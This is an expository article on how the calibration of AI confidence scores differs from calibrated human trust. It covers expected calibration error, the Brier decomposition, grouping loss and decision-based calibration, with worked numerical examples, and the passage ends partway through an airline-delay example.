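# Calibrated AI Confidence Scores and Calibrated Human Trust

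## Two different things called calibration

In the study of forecasts, calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. Many AI systems now display their confidence that an answer is right, as a percentage, a label such as "high confidence" or a phrase such as "probably". A model is calibrated if about 80% of the answers it marks 80% are right, and its other confidence levels match its accuracy equally well.

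Researchers who study how people work with machines also use the word "calibration" to describe a user's trust. Trust is calibrated when the user's beliefs about the system's answers match how often those answers are right. Whether calibrating a model also calibrates its users' trust is partly a mathematical question and partly a psychological one, and both parts require separate definitions of the two properties.

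### Calibration of the model

Write $c$ for the confidence displayed with an answer, and let $y$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model is perfectly calibrated when, for every value of $c$ that it displays,

$$P(y = 1 \mid c) = c.$$

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, gives a looser version of the same requirement, in which confidence should, on average, reflect the probability that the model's answers are correct.

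No test set contains enough answers at exactly 83% to check the condition value by value. The usual practice is to sort the answers into $M$ groups of similar confidence and average the gaps, which gives the expected calibration error, or ECE:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(m) - \text{conf}(m)\,\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, $n_m$ the number in group $m$, $\text{acc}(m)$ the share of that group that is right, and $\text{conf}(m)$ the group's average displayed confidence. An ECE of 0.10 means that a group's average displayed confidence differs from its accuracy by ten percentage points on average. *The ACUTE Protocol* (2026) traces the measure to work by Murphy and Epstein in 1967 and by Naeini and colleagues in 2015. It also notes a weakness: if half of all answers are right, a system that displays 50% for every answer has an ECE of 0, even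 though its score has no resolution, meaning that it does not separate right answers from wrong ones.

Metrics for a model's calibration don't take its users into account. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) counts it as an advantage that existing metrics need only a confidence score and a judgment of correctness for each example. An engineer can compute ECE before anyone has read an answer. The standard repairs, such as temperature scaling and histogram binning, don't involve users either, since they adjust a finished model's scores to fit a set of known outcomes.

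### Trust, belief and reliance

The idea of calibrated trust comes from research on autopilots, process control and ship navigation. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) is the review from which most later work takes its definition of trust. It opens with failures from too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits. Researchers call the first kind of failure misuse and the second disuse.

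Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the user's expectation that the system will help reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the user stands to lose. They place it in a sequence from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour if circumstances allow. Reliance is behaviour, namely whether the user adopts, weighs or sets aside the AI's answer. Separating trust from reliance helps explain why an operator may trust an automatic controller completely and still leave it off when there is no time to engage it or when engaging it is more trouble than doing the job by hand.

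Lee and See define the calibration of trust as how well a person's trust matches the automation's capabilities. Trust above the capabilities is overtrust, and trust below them is distrust. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) credits Lee and See with coining "trust calibration", but they cite Muir (1987) and Lee and Moray (1994) for the idea. Lee and See also say that trust should change substantially when capability does, which they too call resolution, and that it should follow capability from moment to moment, which they call temporal specificity. If a person's trust in a chatbot never changes, it has neither resolution nor temporal specificity, even if it is accurate on average.

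"Capability" is a broad word, though. When a system answers questions, the user most needs to judge how likely a given answer is to be right. The user's estimate of that likelihood is called perceived correctness, and it belongs at the belief end of Lee and See's sequence. Calibrated trust can then mean that perceived correctness agrees with how often the AI is right. This definition leaves out the soundness of the system's workings and the intentions of its designers, both of which Lee and See counted among the grounds of trust. But it puts belief and accuracy on the same numerical scale, so one can be subtracted from the other.

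*Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023) says that a user would ideally rely on a system only when it is correct. Nobody can meet that standard when deciding, because they would already have to know the answer. A workable standard for appropriate reliance is to follow the AI when, and only when, doing so improves the expected result. Reliance can then be appropriate even if the AI turns out to be wrong.

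### One AI, two displays

Suppose an AI answers a long list of questions. It is right 90% of the time on the strong half and 50% of the time on the weak half.

If the system displays 90% on every answer in the strong half and 50% on every answer in the weak half, each number matches the share of answers in that half that are right, so the ECE is 0. But a user impressed by the system might believe that every answer is 95% likely to be right. This user is off by 0.05 on the strong half and 0.45 on the weak half, or 0.25 on average.

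Let the same AI display 99% and 70% instead. Its ECE is now

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,|0.90 - 0.99| + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|0.50 - 0.70| = 0.145.$$

A user with long experience of this system may have learned that it is right nine times in ten when it reports "99" and half the time when it reports "70". That user's perceived correctness is 0.90 on the strong half and 0.50 on the weak half, so the average error is 0.

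| Displayed on strong / weak half | ECE | What the user believes | User's average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 / 50 | 0 | 95% for every answer | 0.25 |
| 90 / 50 | 0 | 90% / 50% (face value) | 0 |
| 99 / 70 | 0.145 | 99% / 70% (face value) | 0.145 |
| 99 / 70 | 0.145 | 90% / 50% (learned) | 0 |

The first user's trust was miscalibrated even though the ECE was perfect, while the last user had calibrated trust despite a poor ECE. In the middle rows, the user takes the displayed confidence at face value, reading 70% as a 70% chance that the AI is right, so the user's error equals the ECE.

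The errors in the table are gaps within each half of the list, which matters for a user who believes 70% of everything. The AI is right on 70% of the whole list, so this user's trust is correct overall, but it is off by 0.20 on both the strong half and the weak half. In Lee and See's terms, the level is right but the resolution is poor.

A further kind of calibration, self-calibration, is the agreement between people's confidence in their own answers and how often those answers are right. Suppose the user, working alone, would be right on 60% of the questions in each half. The best plan is to take the AI's answers on the strong half and keep the user's own on the weak half, which gets 75% right, against 70% for the AI alone. Now suppose the user correctly believes that the AI is right on 90% of the strong half and 50% of the weak half, but also believes that his or her own answers are 95%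 likely to be right. This user never follows the AI and gets only 60% right because of poor self-calibration, even though the display and the user's trust in the AI are both calibrated. This is consistent with Lee and Moray's 1994 experiments, in which, as Visser and colleagues report, operators did not use automation when they trusted it less than they trusted themselves.

Conversely, a user can misjudge the AI's accuracy and still make the best choices available. A user who estimates the AI's accuracy at 75% on the strong half and 55% on the weak half, and correctly estimates their own at 60%, is wrong about the AI by 10 percentage points on average. These estimates still lead the user to choose the AI's answers on the strong half and their own on the weak half, which are the best choices.

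*Knowing What You Know* (2026), a study of how to assign human reviewers to a model's outputs, treats the model's self-knowledge and the human's calibration as "the same construct". This is reasonable for comparing model calibration with human self-calibration, since both measure a party's confidence against its own record, but calibrated trust measures one party's belief against the other's record. The study's main result is about choosing which outputs to review. When people could check only 20% of the cases, choosing them by the model's raw confidence left 36.3% of the real corrections in the unchecked outputs, compared with 29.1% when a separately trained, calibrated estimate was used. This useful gain did not depend on what the reviewers believed about the model.

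### From "when to trust" to "calibrate the model"

Discussions of calibration often switch between the two meanings within a paragraph. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), a research agenda by Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, has a section on calibration that starts with people. Human monitors need to know when to trust a system and when to override it, and if they cannot tell, they may defer too much and cede control. The section then turns to models, whose stated uncertainties are often overconfident, and proposes that models "could become more calibrated". Its example of calibration is a forecaster whose predictions of a 70% chance of rain come true 70% of the time. The research directions that follow all concern the model: calibration on ordinary test data, calibration on data unlike the training data, uncertainty put into words, and confidence for free-form answers. The paper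 offers no study of monitors to support its claim that this work helps them weigh a model's decisions.

That agenda is five years old, but papers still commonly take the same step. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* treats "should we trust this output?" as the practical question of deployment, and identifies calibration as the property that current evaluations fail to measure. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) presents a method for rewriting answers so that their wording conveys calibrated confidence. It starts from the premise that without well-calibrated signals, users risk relying too much on faulty output.

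The plainest case is *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026). It describes a pipeline that estimates the probability of a violation in each case, decides the clear cases automatically and passes the uncertain ones to a larger model and then to a person. "Calibrated trust" is the paper's name for what the pipeline delivers, which is an auditable way of separating the cases that the system should decide alone from those it should escalate. If a wrong decision costs $c_{err}$ and a human review costs $c_{rev}$, the system should decide alone when its confidence exceeds

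$$1 - \frac{c_{rev}}{c_{err}}.$$

Nobody's belief about the system appears in this rule. Trust here has become a property of a score and a threshold.

That is harmless when a threshold makes the decision, which partly explains why the step looks so natural. A threshold rule uses each score as displayed, so calibration provides the full benefit its advocates claim. Suppose an error costs two and a half times as much as a review, which puts the cut-off at 60. With the calibrated scores of 90 and 50, the rule clears the strong half and sends the weak half to a person. With scores of 99 and 70, it clears everything, including the weak half, where one answer in two is wrong.

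A person may also take the score at face value, as in the third row of the table, where lowering the ECE lowers the user's error by the same amount. People who ask a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject often have little else to go on, because they can't check the answer against their own knowledge. The experienced user of the 99-and-70 display is not a good model for most people, because that user had to learn what that system's numbers mean and would have to do so again for the next system, whereas a calibrated 70% means the same thing everywhere. Engineers also control the number but not the reader, so it makes sense for them to fix the number. These are reasons to calibrate models, but they don't show that people take scores at face value, and the inference from a calibrated model to a well-informed user depends on that assumption.

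Some recent papers recognize that good calibration does not by itself ensure appropriate trust. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that calibrated confidence would let users rely on what a model states, but only if they trust that confidence indicates accuracy. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) lists as a limitation that people may overtrust a precise number even when calibration is good in the aggregate. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) says that measuring a model's calibration is often not enough to understand the risk of overreliance. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of calibration in an experiment and concluded that it is "not sufficient on its own".

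### How studies measure calibrated trust

ECE has a formula that anyone can apply, but calibrated trust has no equivalent in general use. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) searched more than 1,000 papers for experiments that tried to calibrate people's trust. Their review, *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, was written for CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. To qualify, a study had to assess trust, define or vary what the system could do, and match the two. Many studies did only part of this. For example, an experiment that showed trust rising after an explanation did not count if it gave no information on whether the system deserved that trust. The review kept 96 publications and identified three ways of matching trust to what the system could do.

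Researchers most often compare a group that works with a reliable system to a group that works with an unreliable one, and infer that trust is calibrated if the reliable system gets higher trust ratings. This comparison shows which system people trust more, but not whether they trust either one the right amount. A user who put the strong half of the example at 95% and the weak half at 90% would count as calibrated, despite badly overtrusting the weak half. Other studies correlate trust with reliability, which uses more of the data but has a similar gap, because trust can rise and fall with reliability and still change far too much or too little.

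A further 18 papers measured behaviour against an ideal. In one, participants looked for dangerous vehicles in a set of images and could either check each image themselves or hand it to an automated aid. They earned credit for both speed and accuracy. The researchers knew how reliable the aid was, so they could work out how many images a participant ought to hand over. They could then count handing over more as overtrust and handing over fewer as under-trust. This method does yield a level. But the reviewers point out that a participant may hand over images because checking them is tedious, in which case the count reflects workload.

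These difficulties stem from a problem of units. Wischnewski and colleagues point out that trust and capability sit on different latent scales, so they can't be compared directly. A rating of 5 out of 7 on a trust questionnaire is neither above nor below an accuracy of 70%. The trust questionnaire that AI researchers use most has 12 items, seven on trust and five on distrust, and its designers meant it to give a single score. Scharowski and colleagues tested it on 1,485 people who watched trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems at work. The single score fitted the data poorly, and the results suggested that trust and distrust are separate factors. If they are, there is no single level of trust to compare with the system's record.

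*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) objects that much empirical work still measures trust with one global rating, although calibration is a relation between trust and capability that changes as people gain experience. Most of the experiments in the CHI review varied the reliability of a whole system, for instance 60% for one group and 90% for another, and only a few varied the confidence attached to single outputs. The experiments are therefore better evidence of whether people can tell a good system from a bad one than of whether people can tell a system's good answers from its bad ones. The reviewers found no field studies and only two papers from medicine.

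*CRiDiT* (2026), a testbed for studying trust during use, comes closer to what the definition requires. It computes a signed gap, human trust minus machine trustworthiness, and treats any gap within a chosen threshold as calibrated, a larger positive gap as over-trust and a larger negative gap as under-trust. With a threshold of 0.10, it would correctly classify the user who believes 95% of everything as calibrated on the strong half (+0.05) and over-trusting on the weak half (+0.45). The result is only as good as the estimates of trust and trustworthiness. Asking people directly for the probability that an answer is right avoids the problem of units, but assumes that they can put a number on what they think.

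Many studies measure what people do instead of what they believe. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, briefly remark, as background to their main argument, that trust calibration and appropriate reliance are distinct concepts which researchers measure in largely the same way. Researchers have used how often a user follows the AI's predictions as a measure of both, and they typically test for appropriate trust by varying the system's trustworthiness and recording how much people rely on it. This is a problem for these studies because behaviour alone can misclassify a user's trust. The user who put the two halves at 75% and 55% made the same choices as someone with perfect beliefs, so a researcher counting agreements would classify that user's trust as calibrated. The same researcher would classify the overconfident user as distrustful for never following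 the AI, even though that user's beliefs about the AI were exactly right.

Benk and Sokol mainly argue that calibrated trust only makes sense when there is a way to tell whether the AI was correct, the standard for correctness stays fixed, and the decision's options and aims are already settled. They describe a hiker in fog who asks an AI system which of two paths to take. The system recommends the shorter path, but that path has no trees to shelter the hiker from a storm, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and is hurt. The recommendation deserved trust about length, but length was the wrong basis for the decision. For open problems like this, they propose that people and AI tools work out together what the decision is about before anyone asks whether to accept an answer. They grant that calibrated trust is a sound aim for well-defined problems. Model calibration has the same limit, since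 calculating ECE also requires every answer to be judged right or wrong.

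## What can be proved about the score alone

The AI in the earlier example is right on 90% of the strong half of a list of questions and on 50% of the weak half. This time its user is right 65% of the time on each half. The best policy is to follow the AI wherever its chance of being right is above 65%.

If the system displays 70% on every answer, its ECE is 0 but the score has no resolution. A user who follows every answer gets 70% right, one who follows none gets 65%, and one who follows some at random scores in between. The user does best by always following the AI, and a sentence in the manual giving the AI's overall accuracy would be just as useful as the score.

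Displaying 90% on the strong half and 50% on the weak half also gives an ECE of 0. A user who believes those numbers follows the AI only on the strong half and gets (90 + 65)/2 = 77.5% right, which is 7.5 percentage points more than before, with the same AI and equally good calibration. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, point out that calibration doesn't distinguish the best possible predictor from one that always gives the average, since both are perfectly calibrated.

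### The guarantee that calibration gives

Calibration does secure something. Gopalan and Hu prove that when a score is perfectly calibrated, a user who decides on the basis of that score alone can do no better than to take it at face value. Write $u(a, y)$ for the payoff of action $a$ when the outcome is $y$, and $\sigma(c)$ for the action that would be best if the chance of a right answer were exactly $c$. Then

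$$E[u(\sigma(c), y)] = \max_{s}\, E[u(s(c), y)],$$

where the maximum runs over every rule $s$ for turning scores into actions. The proof takes one score at a time. Any rule has to treat all the answers marked 80% alike, since it has nothing else to go on, and the payoff from treating them alike depends only on the share of them that is right. In a calibrated system that share is 80%, so the best action for an 80% chance is also the best action for the group.

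Conversely, if face value is the best reading for every possible decision, the score must be calibrated. One decision is enough to show this. Suppose the user names a number $a$ between 0 and 1 and receives $1 - (a - y)^2$. A user who takes the score at face value names $c$. At each score, this earns less on average than naming the true share of right answers, by the square of the gap between $c$ and that share. Face value is therefore the best reading only if there is no gap at any score.

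The theorem only compares different uses of the same score, though. It holds for the constant 70% score, because no rule applied to that score is right more than 70% of the time. The theorem also assumes that the user decides from the score alone. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) shows that the result can fail when the user has private knowledge.

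### Miscalibrated scores that cost nothing

If the AI instead displays 80% on the strong half and 60% on the weak half, each number is ten points off, so the ECE is 0.10. But 80% is still above 65% and 60% is still below it, so the user makes the same choices as with perfect calibration and gets the same 77.5%.

The threshold here depends on the user's own accuracy, but in other decisions it depends on the stakes. In an example from Gopalan and Hu, getting caught in the rain without an umbrella is a loss of 0.9 and carrying one on a dry day is a loss of 0.1, so a person should take the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is at least 10%. If a forecaster announces 60% on days when the true chance is 30%, the person is no worse off, because both figures are above 10% and taking the umbrella is the right choice either way.

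Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, derive the exact cost of miscalibration when there are two options. Suppose that answers with score $c$ are right with frequency $r$, and that the user should follow the AI above a threshold $t$. In the present example, taking the score at face value then costs, per answer,

$$L = \begin{cases} |r - t| & \text{if } t \text{ lies between } c \text{ and } r,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

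Displaying 80 and 60 therefore doesn't lower the accuracy of a user who is right 65% of the time, but it does lower the accuracy of some others. An expert who is right 85% of the time should follow the AI on the strong half, but sees 80 and doesn't, which lowers their accuracy on that half by 5 percentage points. A novice who is right 55% of the time sees 60 on the weak half and wrongly follows the AI, which lowers their accuracy there by the same amount.

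With the display of 99 and 70, the 65% user is the one who loses accuracy. On the weak half, 65 lies between the displayed 70 and the true 50, so the user follows every answer and gets 70% right, no better than with the constant display. But this display still separates the two halves, so a 65% user who knows that "70" means 50% will follow only the answers marked 99 and get 77.5% right.

Any one-to-one relabelling keeps the information, provided the user knows the map. The system could mark the halves A and B, or even swap the calibrated numbers, showing 50% on the strong half and 90% on the weak one. A user who took the swapped display at face value would get 57.5%, which is worse than working alone, but one who knew about the swap would still get 77.5%. Whether people learn such maps is a question for experiments. Merging scores under one label destroys information. A system that shows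 "confident" for every score of 50% or more gives the same label to both halves, so it is no more informative than the constant display.

A user can move the threshold instead of translating the numbers. With scores of 99 and 70, following the AI only above 85 produces the right choices. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that a suitable threshold eliminates all the loss from miscalibration as long as accuracy never falls when the score rises. The swapped display breaks that condition, so it needs relabelling. Moving the threshold and translating the numbers both require knowing how often the AI is right at each score.

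ECE counts every gap, so if only the gaps that straddle a threshold matter, it should be a poor guide to how much a given user would gain from recalibration. Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested this with six pretrained models on 14 datasets for detecting hate speech, at 11 thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99. ECE and three other measures of calibration error correlated very poorly with the improvement in decisions. An estimate based on the cost formula closely tracked the improvement from a standard recalibration method ($r^2 = 0.88$). The decisions came from threshold rules and no people took part, so the result concerns the decisions that the scores could support.

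ECE can also rise when a display becomes more informative. Gopalan and Hu construct a case in which an arbitrarily small change in a score moves the ECE from 0 to almost one half. A similar jump occurs here if the constant 70% becomes 70.1% on the strong half and 69.9% on the weak half. Each number is now about 20 points from the true rate for its half, so the ECE rises from 0 to 0.199. Yet the display separates the halves completely, and anyone who knows the map can get 77.5% from it. An engineer who estimates ECE from groups of similar scores will miss the jump unless a boundary between groups, such as one at 70%, separates the two numbers.

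### Reliability and resolution

The Brier score, a standard measure from weather forecasting, reflects both how well the numbers match the outcomes and how well they separate them. It is the average squared difference between the displayed confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. In 1973 Murphy showed that it splits into three parts, as *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) recounts. With $r(c)$ for the share of answers at score $c$ that are right,

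$$E[(c - y)^2] = \underbrace{E[(c - r(c))^2]}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(r(c))}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(y)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

*An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (2026) gives the two steps behind this result. Among the answers with score $c$, the average squared error is the squared gap $(c - r)^2$ plus the variance of the outcomes, $r(1-r)$, where $r$ is the fraction of those answers that are correct. By the law of total variance, the average of $r(1-r)$ over all answers is the total variance of the outcomes minus the variance of $r$.

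Reliability measures calibration error, so despite the name, a higher value is worse. It uses the squared gaps between confidence and accuracy, while ECE uses the absolute gaps. Uncertainty depends only on how often the AI is right overall. Here that is 70%, so uncertainty is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for every display.

| Displayed on strong / weak half | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | User right, at face value | User right, knowing the map |
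|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 / 70 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 70% | 70% |
| 90 / 50 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| 80 / 60 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| 99 / 70 | 0.145 | 0.024 | 0.04 | 0.194 | 70% | 77.5% |

The last column varies with the resolution but not with the reliability. An engineer can measure both terms by recalibrating the display, which means replacing each displayed number with the true share of right answers. *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* uses recalibration as a simpler way to derive the two terms. The reliability is the amount by which recalibrating lowers the Brier score, which is 0.194 − 0.17 = 0.024 for the display of 99 and 70. The resolution is the amount by which the recalibrated display's score is lower than that of a constant display of the overall average, which is 0.21 − 0.17 = 0.04.

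Recalibration can bring reliability to 0, but it can't create resolution, because the old score is its only input. Answers with the same old score get the same new score, so no adjustment of the constant 70% can identify the half of the answers that are strong. Zhu and Ebert make the same point in notes on verifying weather forecasts, where they write that a statistician can in principle always correct reliability after the fact, but not resolution. In a typical case, *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), an experiment with images of white blood cells, started from a classifier that was right about 94% of the time but displayed too little confidence. Recalibrating it cut reliability from 0.036 to 0.005 and left its accuracy unchanged.

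Bröcker showed in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) that the split holds for any strictly proper score, not just squared error. A score is strictly proper if a forecaster can optimize it only by reporting their true probabilities.

Two calibrated displays with the same resolution can suit different people. The display of 90% and 50% has a resolution of 0.04. So does the display of another AI, also right 70% of the time, that correctly shows 80% on four-fifths of its answers and 30% on the rest. An expert who is right 85% of the time gains from the first AI by following the answers marked 90%, but gains nothing from the second, whose scores never exceed 80%. A novice who is right 40% of the time does better with the second AI (72% against 70%) by using their own judgment on the answers marked 30%.

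The statistician David Blackwell provided a stricter comparison. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* explains that one calibrated score is at least as good as another for every decision-maker if it is a mean-preserving spread of the other, meaning that it has the same average but pushes the probabilities further apart. The display of 90 and 50 is a spread of the constant 70, so no decision-maker does worse by switching to it. Neither of the two AIs with a resolution of 0.04 is a spread of the other, so which is better depends on the decision-maker.

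### Groups that an average hides

Even a calibrated number with good resolution is an average over all the answers that receive it. Suppose half of the answers marked 80% concern easy cases, where the AI is right 95% of the time, and half concern hard cases, where it is right 65% of the time. The average is 80% and the ECE is 0, but 80% is 15 points off for every case. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives a medical example in which a calibrated model assigns a group of patients a 60% risk of cancer, but the true rate could be 100% in one subgroup and only 20% in another.

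For the Brier score, the grouping loss is the variance of the true probabilities among cases that share a score. In the example it is 0.15² = 0.0225. The Brier score is the sum of the calibration loss (Murphy's reliability term), the grouping loss, and an irreducible loss due to chance in the outcomes. If the strong and weak halves contain no finer groups, the constant 70% score has a calibration loss of 0, a grouping loss of 0.04 and an irreducible loss of 0.17. Displaying 90% and 50% instead recovers the 0.04 as resolution.

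What the hidden groups cost again depends on the user's threshold. A user who is right 75% of the time follows every answer marked 80 and gets 80% of them right. If the display told the easy cases from the hard ones, the same user would follow only the easy ones and get 85%. A user who is right 60% of the time loses nothing, because the AI is the better bet in both groups. With $GL$ for the grouping loss at a score, Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove in their 2025 paper that the loss per answer in a choice like this one is at most

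$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{GL + (r - t)^2} - |r - t|\right).$$

The limit is 0.054 for the 75% user, whose actual loss is 0.05, and 0.025 for the 60% user, whose actual loss is 0. For a given grouping loss, the limit is highest when $r$ equals $t$. Hidden groups can therefore cause the largest loss when the score leaves the decision close, which is also when a user is most likely to want its help.

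Grouping loss is harder to measure than calibration error, because nobody observes the true probability for a single case. The method in *Beyond calibration* takes the cases that share a score, uses a decision tree to divide them into regions by their features, and compares accuracy between regions. This gives a lower bound on grouping loss, because it misses differences inside a region. Perez-Lebel and colleagues applied the method to 15 image classifiers trained on ordinary photographs. They found little or no grouping loss on ordinary photographs, but most of the classifiers had substantial grouping loss on a test set of paintings, toys, tattoos and origami, and recalibration didn't remove it. One recalibrated model was strongly overconfident on one group of these images and underconfident on another.

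A language model that sorted questions by topic also showed grouping loss on topics absent from its training data, with no evidence of any on familiar topics. This is reassuring for systems used on data similar to their training data, but a developer who checks only familiar data may miss the problem. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) extends the analysis to models that generate text, whose scores may be calibrated overall but far off for certain types of question.

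Users make the problem worse when they choose which cases to bring. If a share $h$ of the answers marked 80% are hard, the AI is right on $0.95 - 0.30h$ of them. This is the stated 80% at $h = 0.5$, but 71% at $h = 0.8$ and 65% for someone who brings only hard cases. Many people would bring only hard cases, because they answer easy questions themselves and consult the AI when they are stuck. If such a user would have got 75% of those cases right alone, following the AI lowers their accuracy by ten points, even though the model is unchanged and its ECE on the test data is still 0.

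The same arithmetic applies when the mix of cases shifts for other reasons, such as a hospital opening a clinic for complicated referrals. Recalibrating on the new mix would replace the 80 with the correct average, but only until the mix changed again. A display that showed 95 for easy cases and 65 for hard ones would stay calibrated under any mix of the two. Multicalibration, which is calibration within many specified groups, is meant to provide this kind of protection. It fails if accuracy changes within a group or if the relevant groups were not specified.

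Closing these gaps requires information about the cases themselves. In the hate-speech tests, isotonic regression, the simplest recalibration method, improved decisions more than the elaborate methods did. Retraining the model's last layer improved them even more because it could use the content of the text as well as the score, but it required much more computing.

### Calibration defined by decisions

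Since the cost of a bad number depends on the decision, several researchers have defined calibration by the decisions that a score supports. The definitions differ in what they compare the user's result with. Calibration decision loss, which Hu and Wu introduced, compares a user who takes the score at face value with one who translates the same score perfectly. It is the largest shortfall over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. Gopalan and Hu show that

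$$\text{ECE}^2 \le \text{decision loss} \le 2\,\text{ECE}.$$

For the display of 99 and 70, the worst loss is therefore between 0.021 and 0.29 per answer. Because the upper limit applies to every user, a low ECE is valuable to a developer who doesn't know who the users will be. A high ECE shows only that there is some decision in which a trusting user loses at least the square of the ECE.

U-calibration is a weaker requirement than calibration. In *U-Calibration*, Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023) consider a forecaster who doesn't know the users' payoffs and wants none of them to regret relying on the forecasts. A user's regret is how much higher their payoff would have been if they had acted on a constant forecast of the overall average. The U-calibration error is the largest regret of any user with bounded payoffs who takes the forecasts at face value.

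A good Brier score doesn't guarantee that users do at least as well by following the forecasts as by ignoring them. In a counterexample from Kleinberg and colleagues, an event happens half the time, and a forecaster who always announces 0% or 100% is right 80% of the time. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.20, which is better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. But a bettor at nine-to-one odds earns 0.3 per round by following the forecasts and 0.4 by always betting that the event will happen. They prove that no other single scoring rule guarantees this for every user either.

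The display of 99 and 70 has the same defect. Its Brier score of 0.194 beats the constant display's 0.21, but it can make a specialist who is right 95% of the time less accurate. The specialist never follows the AI when it always shows 70%, and so stays at 95%, but drops to 92.5% by taking the 99 and 70 at face value and following the AI on the strong half of cases.

The display of 80 and 60 passes the test despite its ECE of 0.10, because it doesn't leave a user worse off than the constant 70% would at any threshold. Checking thresholds is enough because, as Kleinberg and colleagues show, any bounded user's regret is a weighted sum of regrets from single-threshold decisions. Calibrated forecasts always pass too, since no user's regret exceeds four times the calibration error.

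The weaker standard is also easier to meet when forecasts arrive one after another and the outcomes may follow any pattern. Over $T$ forecasts, a method can keep total U-calibration error to the order of $\sqrt{T}$, whereas no method can guarantee a total calibration error below the order of $T^{0.528}$. But low U-calibration error guarantees less. The constant 70% has zero U-calibration error, and the error can be zero even when a user is far from making the best use of the score.

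Decision calibration was designed for questions with many possible answers. A skin-lesion classifier may be calibrated in its top answer, "benign mole, 70%", while the smaller probabilities it gives to other diagnoses are wrong. A doctor deciding on a biopsy needs one of those smaller probabilities, the one for melanoma. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) lists this problem among the drawbacks of calibrating only the top answer. Calibrating the whole set of probabilities would solve it, but the amount of data required grows exponentially with the number of possible answers.

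*Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021) proposes a weaker requirement, that predictions be indistinguishable from the truth to a chosen set of decision-makers. If each decision-maker has a limited number of actions, the amount of data needed is manageable. The paper reports that its method led to better decisions than existing methods in tests on skin lesions and on a standard set of photographs.

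Decision calibration also guarantees that a decision-maker covered by the definition can accurately estimate the expected loss from acting on the predictions, according to *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making* (2024). Without this guarantee, users can make the right choices and still misjudge how well they will do. With scores of 80 and 60, the user who is right 65% of the time chooses perfectly but expects to get 72.5% right and actually gets 77.5%. With scores of 99 and 70, the same user expects 84.5% and gets 70%.

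The guarantee covers only the decision-makers in the chosen set. Suppose the system displays 50% on the weak half of its answers and randomly displays 85% or 95% on the strong half. A user who is right 65% of the time follows all the strong answers and correctly expects 90% of them to be right on average. A user who is right 92% of the time follows only the answers marked 95%, expecting to gain three percentage points of accuracy on them, but loses two because only 90% of those answers are right.

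## When the user knows something the model does not

Gopalan and Hu proved that a user who has only a calibrated score can do no better than take it at face value. Most users have other evidence too. A doctor has examined the patient, and a traveller can look around the airport. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez proved in 2023 that when users have such evidence, in some cases every sensible way of using even a perfectly calibrated score is worse than the best possible way.

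### Monotone policies

In their model, a user has to bet on a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a flight will leave late. The AI has some of the facts and shows a confidence $a$ that the outcome will be yes. This differs slightly from confidence that an answer is right, since 40% for "late" is the same forecast as 60% for "on time". The user has facts that the AI lacks and forms a separate confidence $h$ in the same outcome. The user then decides yes or no, and the payoff depends on the decision and the outcome.

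A policy is a rule that turns each pair of confidences into a decision. It is monotone if raising $a$, $h$ or both never changes the decision from yes to no. Monotone policies include always following the AI, ignoring it, averaging the two confidences, and saying yes only when both are high. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect monotone behaviour from a rational user, who trusts a prediction more when its confidence is higher.

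Their Theorem 3 states that in some cases every monotone policy does worse than the best policy based on the same two confidence values, even though the AI is perfectly calibrated and the user's own confidence is informative.

Suppose the AI has only weather data and displays a 40% chance of a late departure on fair days and 60% on stormy days. The traveller has no forecast but can see the gate, and leans towards "late" when it is crowded. On a fair day this is a good instinct, because a crowd usually means that the plane hasn't arrived. On a stormy day the sign reverses. An empty gate usually means that the airline has told passengers to stay away, while a crowd means that it has called them to board. If the four combinations are equally common, the true chances of a late departure might be:

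| | Gate quiet (user leans no) | Gate crowded (user leans yes) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI displays 40% | 5% | 75% | 40% |
| AI displays 60% | 85% | 35% | 60% |
| Average | 45% | 55% | 50% |

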